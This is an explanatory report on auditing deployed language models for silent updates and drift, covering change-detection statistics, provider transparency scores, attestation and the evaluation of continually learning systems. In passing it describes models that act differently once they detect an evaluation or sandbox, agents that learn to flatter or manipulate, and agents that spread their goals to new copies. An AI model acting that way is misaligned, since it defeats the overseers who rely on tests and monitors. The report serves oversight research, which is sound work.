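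*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a model 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it flagged a model hosted by a company called Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to a different hardware provider after a machine failed, so the system had correctly detected a change even though nobody had updated the model.

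### The arithmetic of false alarms

An auditor who tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an endpoint that never changes will produce about 88 alarms a year. The log-probability study covered a combined 42.8 years of monitoring across all its endpoints. At that rate it would have produced about 3,750 false alarms, or roughly a hundred for each suspected change it reported.

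Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by reporting a change only when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule kept the number of alarms low, but its true error rate is unknown.

The rule also works poorly for a model that keeps learning, because each reading compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them. If the average log-probability of every token moved by 0.01 an hour, always in the same direction, each comparison would show a change of 0.24, far below the threshold, although the total change would reach 1.68 within a week. As with bio-creep in medical devices, the remedy is to compare each reading with a fixed reference point, as the border-input study did.

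Statisticians have a better solution to the false alarms, called testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the endpoint has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1 per cent, no matter how many bets the auditor makes or when they stop. An auditor who raises the alarm only at $100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the endpoint, compared with 1 per cent every hour.

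Suppose the unchanged model answers "A" to a border input exactly half the time. The auditor starts with $1 and bets half of the current money on "A" each time. An "A" multiplies the money by 1.5 and a "B" by 0.5, which is fair because the average is 1. If an update makes the model always answer "A", the auditor passes $100 after 12 answers (1.5¹² ≈ 130). To catch a change in either direction, the auditor can split the dollar into two 50-cent funds, one betting on "A" and the other on "B", and then needs 14 answers. While the model is unchanged, betting half each time soon loses most of the money, which leaves little to bet with when a change comes. Real versions therefore adjust the stakes according to earlier results.

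*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared this kind of test with what Li describes as the usual industry practice of repeating an ordinary test on recent data at a 5 per cent error rate. The ordinary test raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of the 60 runs with a change, it raised an alarm before the change happened.

### From any change to a change that matters

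An alarm doesn't show what caused it or whether the cause matters. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been a superficial change in how the provider turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and compare how often it picks each one. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But some models failed the test after a minor change in settings, even though the reseller was serving the right model.

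Changes outside the weights can also matter. According to the border-input study, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. An alarm would have been useful, but the size of the statistic is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance they measured between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed. An average distance can also hide a rare but dangerous reversal.

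A test that detects any change at all is useless for a model that never stops learning. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning would probably raise an alarm after most of the updates that Cursor makes to Composer every five hours. Similarly, in November 2025, nearly every set of answers that Leshin and colleagues collected from a Moonshot model hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, although the same model was completely stable when Moonshot hosted it.

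Border inputs may also fail to reveal later updates, because once one update has broken the tie, the model gives the same answer every time. The auditor would have to keep finding new border inputs, and would lose the fixed point of comparison each time.

A useful alarm would ignore changes below a chosen size and track behaviour that people care about. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adds such a tolerance to testing by betting. A separate program scores each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and the auditor bets on the difference between the current model's scores and those of an approved baseline. After each bet, the test deducts a small amount that depends on the tolerance, so the auditor makes money in the long run only if the difference is larger than the tolerance.

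They tried this on five versions of a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five had become more toxic, and one was worse than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. When they set the tolerance to the difference that ordinary sampling settings make, the test caught all five. At higher tolerances it passed the milder cases, as intended. It needed hundreds or at most a few thousand answers. The method is close to what a step limit needs, because a regulator could approve one version and choose how far later ones may depart from it on each behaviour. It isn't designed to find isolated changes such as a hidden trigger, and nobody has worked out how to set tolerances for many behaviours at once.

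It also needs a reliable scorer. If the scorer is itself an AI model behind an API, its provider may update it, and a stable product will then seem to drift. To catch this, Li regularly gives the scorer a fixed set of old answers that people have marked. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the scorer has changed. Two separate bets show whether it has become harsher or more lenient. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the scorer, the system attributed the change to the scorer in all 60 runs.

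The direction of a change also matters for the product. A model that refuses more dangerous requests may have moved as far from the anchor as one that refuses fewer. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford (not the Anthropic co-founder) measures both size and direction in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). To check the instrument, he first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. He then fine-tunes the model on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers and sees how far the readings move. The instrument can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, which a single score for all the questions would have missed.

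Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide drift. One of his two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even after training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and the shift appeared only when the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as that share rose. An auditor who tests only the default setting could miss a change that customers will see when they turn reasoning off to save money.

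### What an outsider can't sample

All of these methods assume that the auditor gets the same model as everyone else, but the API may not provide it. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o both in ChatGPT and through the API, using the alias that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's behaviour. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, while the ChatGPT version referred people to outside help 40 times as often. Testing in ChatGPT was slow because research assistants had to copy each message by hand.

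A provider could also recognise a test. Few customers send the letter "x" every hour, so a dishonest provider could route such requests to the old model and everything else to a new one. It would risk its reputation if caught, and auditors can make the deception harder by using more varied prompts, though these cost more. A provider's contract terms may also restrict testing.

Even an honest provider may serve several versions at once. When OpenAI tries a new version on a small share of users, an outside auditor will probably not be among them. If the share is 1 per cent, an auditor with ten accounts has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the new version.

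In the extreme case, personalisation may give every user a different system. An auditor can open an account, give it an invented history and track how the answers change, but this shows only how the product adapted to the auditor. Someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for a year has a system with its own memories and perhaps its own weights, and outsiders can send it prompts only if the user or the provider lets them.

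## Can outsiders link a safety report to the model being served?

An auditor who can prove that a model has changed may still not know whether the company's safety report describes the old version, the new one or neither. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a public link between safety reports and served models at nine AI companies and didn't find a complete link at any of them. They call an update silent if it materially affects what users get and the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and date. A change to a safety filter can therefore be a silent update even if the weights stay the same.

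### The scorecard

The nine companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Abraham and Bucknall scored each one on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety evaluations, for a maximum of 37 points. They also scored seven hosting services, which run other companies' models, on four separate questions.

One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but didn't rescore the companies. When every company got zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. The zeros are therefore more reliable than the totals, which another scorer might have put a point or two higher or lower.

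The average was 16.4 points, and the totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the scorer could check. Companies can earn points for things as different as a machine-readable changelog and a long notice period before retiring a model, so some of the individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
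|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the safety report covers | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

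Most of these companies test their models and publish the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a dated snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who gets a different result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong, the two methods differed or the model has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes this problem.

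Anthropic came closest to naming the tested model. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names have referred to fixed snapshots, and it states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it evaluated the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but outsiders can't reproduce those figures on the released model. They also must trust Anthropic that the snapshot they are using is the one it tested.

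OpenAI's API used to return a code called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI described as identifying the configuration behind each response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes in two months by sending the same prompt to six model names. Even the dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. The code also depends on hardware and software, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI changed the weights. Hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues had found no suspected changes at OpenAI.

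The codes did show which snapshot an alias pointed to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI has since deprecated the field that held the codes, and its newer API doesn't return it.

### What an alias hides

DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under the name deepseek-chat from May 2024 to December 2025. A business that wrote the name into its software at the start would have used ten different models without changing its code. Some of the changes were large. The release on 24 March 2025 raised the model's score on AIME, a difficult maths competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. Two releases in September 2025 came a week apart. None of the ten entries reports a safety test, and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven of the scorecard's questions about safety evaluations.

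DeepSeek announced these releases. The alias hid them from the software that used it and from that software's users, but anyone who read the log could work out which version was live on a given day.

A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat at V4-Flash. It told developers to switch to deepseek-v4-flash or its larger counterpart before it retired the old name in July. DeepSeek also retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash in July, and in September began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash.

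The model behind a chatbot is even harder to identify. None of the seven companies in the study with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot it used. DeepSeek has since done so, announcing in October 2026 that its app and website had moved to V4.1-Flash-1017, the same version that developers were getting.

The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. Unlike OpenAI's own API, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to GPT-5 by default. Storing a model's weights at lower precision can change its answers. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. A safety report based on the developer's version may therefore not describe what a host's customers get.

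### Fixing a version with a hash

Replicate, a hosting service, had the best method Abraham and Bucknall found for keeping a model version fixed. It relies on a hash, a short string calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

Replicate's customers can request a particular version of a model by its 64-character ID (*Run all models with the same API endpoint*, 2025). A model's author publishes a new version after retraining the model, fixing a bug or updating the software it depends on. Older versions stay available, according to Replicate's *Model versions*. An evaluator can therefore publish the ID with a test result so that someone else can repeat the test on the same version a year later.

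This doesn't apply to Replicate's more than 100 "official" models, which customers can call by name alone. Replicate promises in *Official models* to keep these up to date with the latest version, so their names work like any other alias. Even with an ID, customers have to trust Replicate to run the version they requested, because the API returns only the model's output. The host scores don't distinguish a hash from a weaker identifier. Replicate got three points out of four, and so did five of the other six hosts.

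The hash of a published file may also fail to identify the weights in use. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports teaching models new facts without altering their released files. Those files store rounded weights, and the method changes the running weights by amounts too small to affect the rounding, storing the changes in a separate file. The researchers don't claim that tests of the released model still apply to the updated one.

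### Attestation and update logs

Hardware attestation could show which weights are running. When the provider loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, it commits to the weights and serving software. The system then signs each answer with a key tied to that configuration. Any change to the configuration produces a different record.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a design that also includes the safety test. The protected hardware runs the evaluation and signs a statement linking the model's hash to the result. It can later sign another statement linking the model and its result to a user's prompt and the answer. This would provide the confirmation that none of the nine companies offered.

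Attestation has serious limits, though. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it gives no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system. It also needs the provider's cooperation, and running it at commercial scale would require a key management system that the AI industry doesn't have.

A public log could record the order of a model's updates. In the *Atlas* (2025) design, companies submit signed records of their models and of each change to them. The log hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. Altering an old record would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier final hash could detect the alteration. For a year of updates at the pace of Cursor's Composer, one every five hours, proving that a particular record is in the log takes only about 11 steps.

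A log like this depends on the company to submit every update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips could do some of the recording. Each chip would occasionally save a signed hash of the weights held in its memory. The paper rates this as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

### Weights that change every day

Suppose a company updates a model daily and a full evaluation takes two weeks. When the report comes out, the hash in it belongs to weights that the company replaced nearly two weeks earlier. Even if attestation worked perfectly, customers would learn only that the report describes a different model. They couldn't tell whether the difference matters, because a harmless update changes the hash as completely as a dangerous one.

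*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes a way to prove how far a model's weights have moved without revealing them. In one version, the company gives each weight's change a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. If two weights change by 3 and 4, the total is 7 or 1, ignoring its sign. The average of the squares, (49 + 1)/2 = 25, equals 3² + 4², so larger changes tend to give larger totals. The company repeats this with many random sets of signs and proves cryptographically that every total is below a limit.

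Outsiders could use such a proof to check each day that a model was still within a set distance of its anchor. So far, Shang and colleagues have tried the method only on synthetic data and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The fine-tuning experiments showed that distance in weights is a poor guide to behaviour, and Shang and colleagues say that a model inside the limit still needs safety tests.

| Method | Could prove | Could not prove |
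|---|---|---|
| Hash | Today's weights are, or aren't, the tested ones | How different they are |
| Attestation | Which day's weights produced an answer | That those weights are safe |
| Update log | Nobody has altered the old entries | That the company logged every update |
| Drift proof | The weights are within a set distance of the anchor | That behaviour has changed little |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns of a "considerable gap" between recording a model's history on a blockchain and having meaningful assurance that the model is trustworthy. For a model that changes daily, these methods would be most useful for enforcing a limit that evaluators had already justified by testing the model's behaviour.

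### Contracts that may discourage testing

Outsiders can also run their own tests on the served model and compare the results with the company's report. Six of the nine companies have terms that might discourage this. Cohere prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader restrictions on competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

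The scorecard treats both kinds of clause alike, so it doesn't show that six companies ban independent tests. The study's main example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would do the same to a university. Researchers have openly published many tests of these companies' models.

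The restrictions still matter because a researcher can't be sure how a company will interpret its own terms. A company that allows benchmarking also isn't necessarily open in other ways. The three companies whose terms allow it (Meta, DeepSeek and AI21) all scored below average, while Cohere earned the highest percentage of the points available to it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to be open about their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The timing of that notice would matter, because a provider that knew of a test beforehand could prepare for it.

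### Three triggers

Rules that refer to a "material change" or a "substantial modification" rarely say how much behaviour must change. Abraham and Bucknall want to replace such phrases with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability.** The provider must do a full re-evaluation if an update moves benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes what the model refuses in a fixed safety test, or gives it a dangerous ability it didn't have.
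- **Drift.** The provider must update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold. The shift could be in their content or in how reliably they follow a required format.
- **Component.** The provider must log a disclosure within a fixed period if it changes another part of the system, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the router, the available tools or the amount of computation per answer.

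The component trigger fills a gap, because most existing rules apply to the model and not to the parts around it. It would cover OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time and the bioweapons classifiers that Anthropic left off for months. But both cases involved mistakes, which a company can't disclose until it finds them.

The capability trigger might not have covered GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, which was neither a new ability nor necessarily a change in refusals. If the flattery set off only the drift trigger, OpenAI could have met its duty by describing it accurately and leaving the update in place. Even the capability trigger isn't a step limit, because it doesn't require the provider to hold back an update until the re-evaluation is finished.

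Continuous learning would expose other gaps. The list of components doesn't include the weights or a user's stored memories, so a company could retrain a model every day without giving notice, as long as each version stayed below the other two thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall also don't specify whether a provider should compare each update with the previous version or with an anchor.

The paper raises several objections to its own proposal. Any numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and somebody else would have to decide which behaviours matter and how much change to allow. The paper also predicts that providers will resist, because the triggers would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to update. The proposal works best for models that a company runs on its own servers, and it does not yet address models that anyone can download and modify.

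Providers could also train their models to do well on the reference tests while the models' behaviour changed in ways the tests don't measure. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they don't think either would solve the problem completely. Results from new tests also couldn't be compared with old results unless the provider kept the anchor available, as Replicate does with old versions.

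## Evaluating a learning system by the paths it can take

If a model changes every day, any report on it describes an earlier version, and faster testing only shortens the delay. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed that evaluators also study how such a system changes. Before release, evaluators would map the kinds of behaviour that months of use could produce. After release, they would forecast how each copy's behaviour will change, so that someone can intervene before it does. The proposal is largely preparation for products that nobody sells yet, but it already applies to assistants that store memories.

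### How far learning in use has got

As of October 2026, deployed language models "remain largely static", according to Google Research's *The sleep framework*. A model that learned fully from use would act, gather experience, choose what was worth learning and write it into its own weights, without anyone running the process. No team had completed that loop as of July, according to GeekPark's *Sutton and an OpenAI co-founder are betting on continual learning, and a Chinese team has entered with a model* (2026).

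Researchers have methods for parts of continual learning. MIT News describes SEAL, an MIT method in which a model writes its own study sheets on something a user has told it, then memorises them by updating its weights. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module changes its weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, also from Google, gives a network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. Google's demonstration model for Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in *Teaching AI to learn* that all these approaches still depend on people to give the model neatly prepared data.

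*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) builds on Nested Learning. Its model alternates between active periods, when it takes in new data, and sleep periods, when it consolidates recent memories. If companies adopt a similar design, the end of each sleep period would be a natural time to re-evaluate the model.

Products that seem to learn, such as Claude, are mostly saving notes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of continual learning. It finds that systems that save memories or revise their own instructions are already arriving, often with a person approving each change. Routine weight updates are further off because businesses worry about privacy, poisoned data and whether they could audit or undo what the model had learned.

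Some products make it cheap to retrain a small part of a model. Macaron V1, which the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab released in July 2026, adds four trainable adapters of a billion weights each to a frozen model of 744 billion weights. Its developers can teach it a new skill by training another adapter, but they still have to decide to do so. Among commercial models, Cursor's Composer comes closest to learning from use, but the company still runs the training.

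### A profile that moves

A system's full internal state, including its weights, memories and current conversation, is far too large to evaluate directly, and evaluators can't compare it with another system's. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a behavioural profile, a set of scores for capabilities (such as planning or helping with chemistry) and propensities (such as honesty or refusing harmful requests). They compare this to how psychologists describe people by a few stable traits instead of their genes and life history.

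As the system learns, its profile changes, and the path of those changes is its trajectory. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant might at first score 40 out of 100 for finding security flaws and refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests. After six months with a security researcher, it might score 60 and refuse 85 per cent. Another copy of the same release might hardly have changed after six months with a web designer.

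The profile leaves out individual facts the system has learned, as well as its tools and permissions, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call affordances. An assistant that has memorised a company's password could do serious damage without any change in its scores. A new permission would therefore need its own check, similar to the component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose.

### The sandbox: months of simulated use

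To find out which profiles a system can reach, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories:

1. They start a copy in the state in which the company plans to release it.
2. The copy works through a series of sessions and gets feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflection.
3. It learns from those sessions just as the product would, by saving notes or by changing its weights.
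4. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off its learning and test its capabilities and propensities.
5. They switch its learning back on and continue.

The sessions can come from a script, which suits deliberate attacks, from simulated users who react to what the system does, or from tasks the system chooses for itself. Simulated users can reveal feedback loops that a fixed script would never show. For example, if a flattering answer gets a warm reply, the system may learn to flatter more.

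A sandbox run has to simulate at least as much experience as a real copy will have before its next evaluation. A shorter run could miss a late collapse like the collapse of Shao's customer-service agent.

Making that experience realistic is hard. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, points out that evaluators may be able to invent a memory store as large as a real one but not the chains of cause and effect inside it. A real assistant's notes from June might record the result of advice it gave in March based on something it learned in January. Even if invented memories are good enough, creating them makes each audit more expensive.

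### The monitor: forecasting where a copy is heading

Each sandbox run also produces training data for a monitor, a separate model that predicts how a system will change. Each training example consists of the system's state at some point, the sessions that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. Given enough examples, the monitor can learn to predict the later profile from the state and the sessions. It doesn't need to work out the future weights or explain why the behaviour changes.

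After release, the company would apply the monitor to real copies. A useful forecast would give a probability, such as a 4 per cent chance that within two weeks a copy will refuse fewer than 90 per cent of harmful requests. Forecasting further ahead is harder, because the system's own answers affect what its user asks next. The monitor should also raise an alarm when a copy becomes less predictable or when its recent inputs look like an attack.

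The forecast is the main defence against an attack, because an attacker can choose inputs that ordinary users would never produce. The sandbox matters more for accidental drift, since it shows how often ordinary use changes the model for the worse.

Little evaluation of this kind exists yet, and current benchmarks for systems with memory cover only narrow situations. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early monitor, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will shift as evidence builds up within a conversation. They want evaluators to begin with today's chatbots and agents, so that they learn where forecasting works before companies let models change their own weights.

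### Small differences that grow

A forecast works only if similar copies with similar experiences keep behaving similarly. In a chaotic system they don't, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but can't forecast the weather months ahead, because they never know the atmosphere's exact present state. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning systems could also be chaotic, though they have no direct evidence.

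One of Mind Lab's experiments shows that small differences in training can matter. The researchers trained 198 adapters for the same model, with the same objective and method, and varied only the order of the data and which parts of it they masked. A single adapter scored 36.4 per cent on a mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by one adapter raised the score to 43.8 per cent, and taking the most common answer from all 198 adapters raised it to 48.7 per cent, according to GeekPark. The adapters' mistakes therefore differed by more than the randomness in one adapter's answers would explain. The experiment doesn't show chaos, which would require the differences to keep growing.

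Evaluators can prove chaos with a single pair of nearly identical copies that diverge rapidly, but to rule it out they would need a guarantee that covers every state the system could reach, including states that never came up in the sandbox.

### End states that testing may miss

A learning system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into and tends not to leave. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. Stored memories can create attractors, because an agent consults its old notes when deciding what to do, then saves the result as another note.

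Suppose an agent handles refund requests by following the majority decision in its saved cases. People decide the first five cases, and the agent decides the rest. If people grant three of the five, the agent grants the sixth and saves it, which strengthens the majority, so it grants every later request too. If people grant only two, the agent refuses every later request, so one early case can permanently determine the agent's behaviour.

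If each of the first five cases has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a refund, about 0.9 per cent of agents will learn to grant everything. A sandbox test of 100 runs has a 42 per cent chance of producing no such agent, while a company running a million copies would have about 8,600 of them. An attacker who controlled three of the first five cases could produce one every time, and the agent would keep granting refunds long after the attacker had left.

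This agent is fully predictable after its first five cases, so it has several end states but isn't chaotic. Conversely, a chaotic system can have only one attractor. Evaluators would have to check for both multiple end states and chaos, and a sandbox in which every run ends well can't rule out either.

### How long a forecast lasts

If errors do grow exponentially, the growth rate could be used to set a re-evaluation interval. Let *d*₀ be the error in the evaluators' first measurement and *k* the rate at which it grows. After a time *t* the error is *d*(*t*) = *d*₀*e*^(*kt*). The forecast remains useful until the error reaches *D*, the largest that evaluators can tolerate, which happens at

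*t* = (1/*k*) × ln(*D*/*d*₀).

Pacchiardi and colleagues give neither this formula nor a measured growth rate, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose evaluators can measure a copy's refusal rate to within 1 percentage point (*d*₀ = 0.01) and can tolerate an error of 10 points (*D* = 0.1). If *k* is 0.1 a day, errors double about once a week, and the forecast lasts 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days.

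| Assumptions | Forecast lasts |
|---|---|
| As above | 23 days |
| Tolerable error of 20 points | 30 days |
| First measurement ten times as precise | 46 days |
| Errors grow twice as fast | 12 days |

Measuring more precisely takes much more testing and gains little time. If a copy refuses about 95 per cent of harmful requests, evaluators need some 1,800 test prompts to measure that rate to within 1 percentage point and 180,000 to measure it to within 0.1. This hundredfold increase in testing would extend the forecast by 23 days. Designing a system that diverges half as fast would extend it by the same amount.

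Evaluators could estimate *k* in the sandbox by giving two nearly identical copies the same sessions and measuring how quickly they diverge. A gap that grows from 1 point to 2 in a week implies a *k* of about 0.1 a day. Using the fastest growth they observe would be safer than using the average, because the average would leave the most volatile copies untested for too long. Counting sessions may also work better than counting days, because a copy used 200 times a day has more chances to change than one used twice a day.

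Even then, 23 days is the longest wait the forecast can justify, and a test may be needed sooner. If the monitor forecasts that a copy's refusal rate will fall from 95 per cent by 1 point a day, the forecast for day 12 is 83 per cent, with an error of 3.3 points. The rate could already be below the lowest acceptable level of 80 per cent by then, so the copy has to be tested by day 11.

On its own, this calculation only determines when a new test is needed. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating more experience than the forecast covers. If learning can resume only after the copy passes a new evaluation, the gate is a full step limit. It doesn't require separate generations, and the user can keep using the assistant while its learning is off.

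Developers might avoid the problem with a contractive update rule, which makes differences between copies shrink over time (a negative *k*). Forecasts would then stay accurate for much longer, but the behaviour they predict could still be bad. For example, every copy might learn to flatter its user.

### Limiting how far a system can move

Other proposals would restrict the change itself, which leaves less to forecast. Fazl Barez, who co-wrote the trajectory paper, suggests drift bounds in his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay about CodeBot. These would trigger a new evaluation automatically, but he doesn't specify how to measure drift.

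*RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The formula is *D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)], where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If 20 of 1,000 test requests get a different outcome, the drift is 2 per cent, and someone can inspect those 20. The measure misses changes within an answer. The update that made GPT-4o flattering might have scored zero, because the model answered the same questions before and after it. RADE also compares consecutive versions, whereas a drift bound would need to compare each version with a fixed anchor.

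*DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs of agents with stored memories to isolate a memory's effects. It scores the effect on the agent's next action, such as which tool it picks, separately from later effects on security and on the task. This separation is useful because a note such as "skip the confirmation step" might make the agent less secure without changing the result of a task.

Barez also wants companies to log what a model learns from use. A log could help investigators trace a fault to the experiences that caused it and decide how much learning to undo, but it wouldn't limit drift.

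His more ambitious idea is to separate the stable parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Titans and Macaron V1 already have a frozen core, but the learning part also affects every answer, so the model's behaviour can still change. GeekPark reports that research led by John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an American AI company, found adapters as effective as full fine-tuning for most post-training. Training an adapter can therefore probably also make a model stop refusing. An adapter's clearer advantage is that the company can remove it and get the original model back exactly.

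Researchers might eventually be able to check a model's safety behaviour by examining its internal features. Barez suggests that if they knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check them after every update and might notice damage before the model's answers changed. But current methods describe a fixed network, and nobody has a mature way to track such features as the network learns.

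### Bounded and readable updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes systems by whether their updates are bounded or can move them arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It also distinguishes them by whether people can read what the system has learned. The post argues that learning is much safer if it is both bounded and readable, as when an agent keeps notes in plain text. A company can search such notes for worrying goals and delete the notes if the agent has changed too much.

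This is good advice, but readable notes can still do harm. The notes that made Shao's coding agent refuse less often described strategies that had worked, and a reviewer might have found nothing alarming in any of them individually. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on its goals by starting new agents with the same files. If copies share a memory store, one copy's bad habit can spread to the rest.

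Notes may be enough for most office work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that improvements in text memory will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. The August post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing entire new fields would require changes to the weights. If he is right, developers working on the hardest scientific problems will have a strong reason to accept unbounded updates.

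For agents whose weights do change, the post suggests regular character training, which reinforces the values and personality that the developer intended. A company might do a little of it every day before putting the model back into service, because work in deployment acts as another stage of training, one that rewards success at the job. An AI sales agent might become more manipulative over time, as people in sales often do. Daily correction could counter this, but each correction is another update. The fine-tuning experiments showed that a repaired model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its earlier training.

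According to the post, companies could plausibly keep unbounded learners mostly for internal use and release snapshots as often as they can evaluate them. The public would then get distinct generations of models again, and an ordinary step limit could apply to each snapshot. The internal system would still change continuously and would probably be more capable. Competition could also end the arrangement if someone released an unbounded learner with open weights that did much better work.

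When a limit fails, the company can pause learning or roll it back. Pausing does little harm, so an automatic system can do it even if many of its alarms are false. Rolling back removes useful learning along with the bad. If the last good state is three weeks old, the user loses three weeks of corrections and preferences.

### Testing without teaching

Switching off learning during the tests, as in the sandbox, largely removes the risk that a system will learn to pass the tests by taking them. A company could test a live product the same way by copying a user's assistant, testing the copy with its learning off, and then deleting the copy.

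Tests can still shape a system that never trains on their questions, because a company that keeps only the updates that score well is selecting for passing. A system might also learn from other sources what an evaluation looks like and behave more carefully when it detects one. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system allowed to choose its own tasks in the sandbox might explore differently once it detects the sandbox. Fresh tests and realistic simulated users would reduce both problems.

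Existing safeguards, such as filters on a model's output, may not be enough for a system that keeps learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to remain useful for things like toxic language, which are harmful whatever the system has learned. But developers adjust many monitors to the version they release. As the system learns, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may raise false alarms about requests the system now handles well and miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

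### Copies that nobody tests

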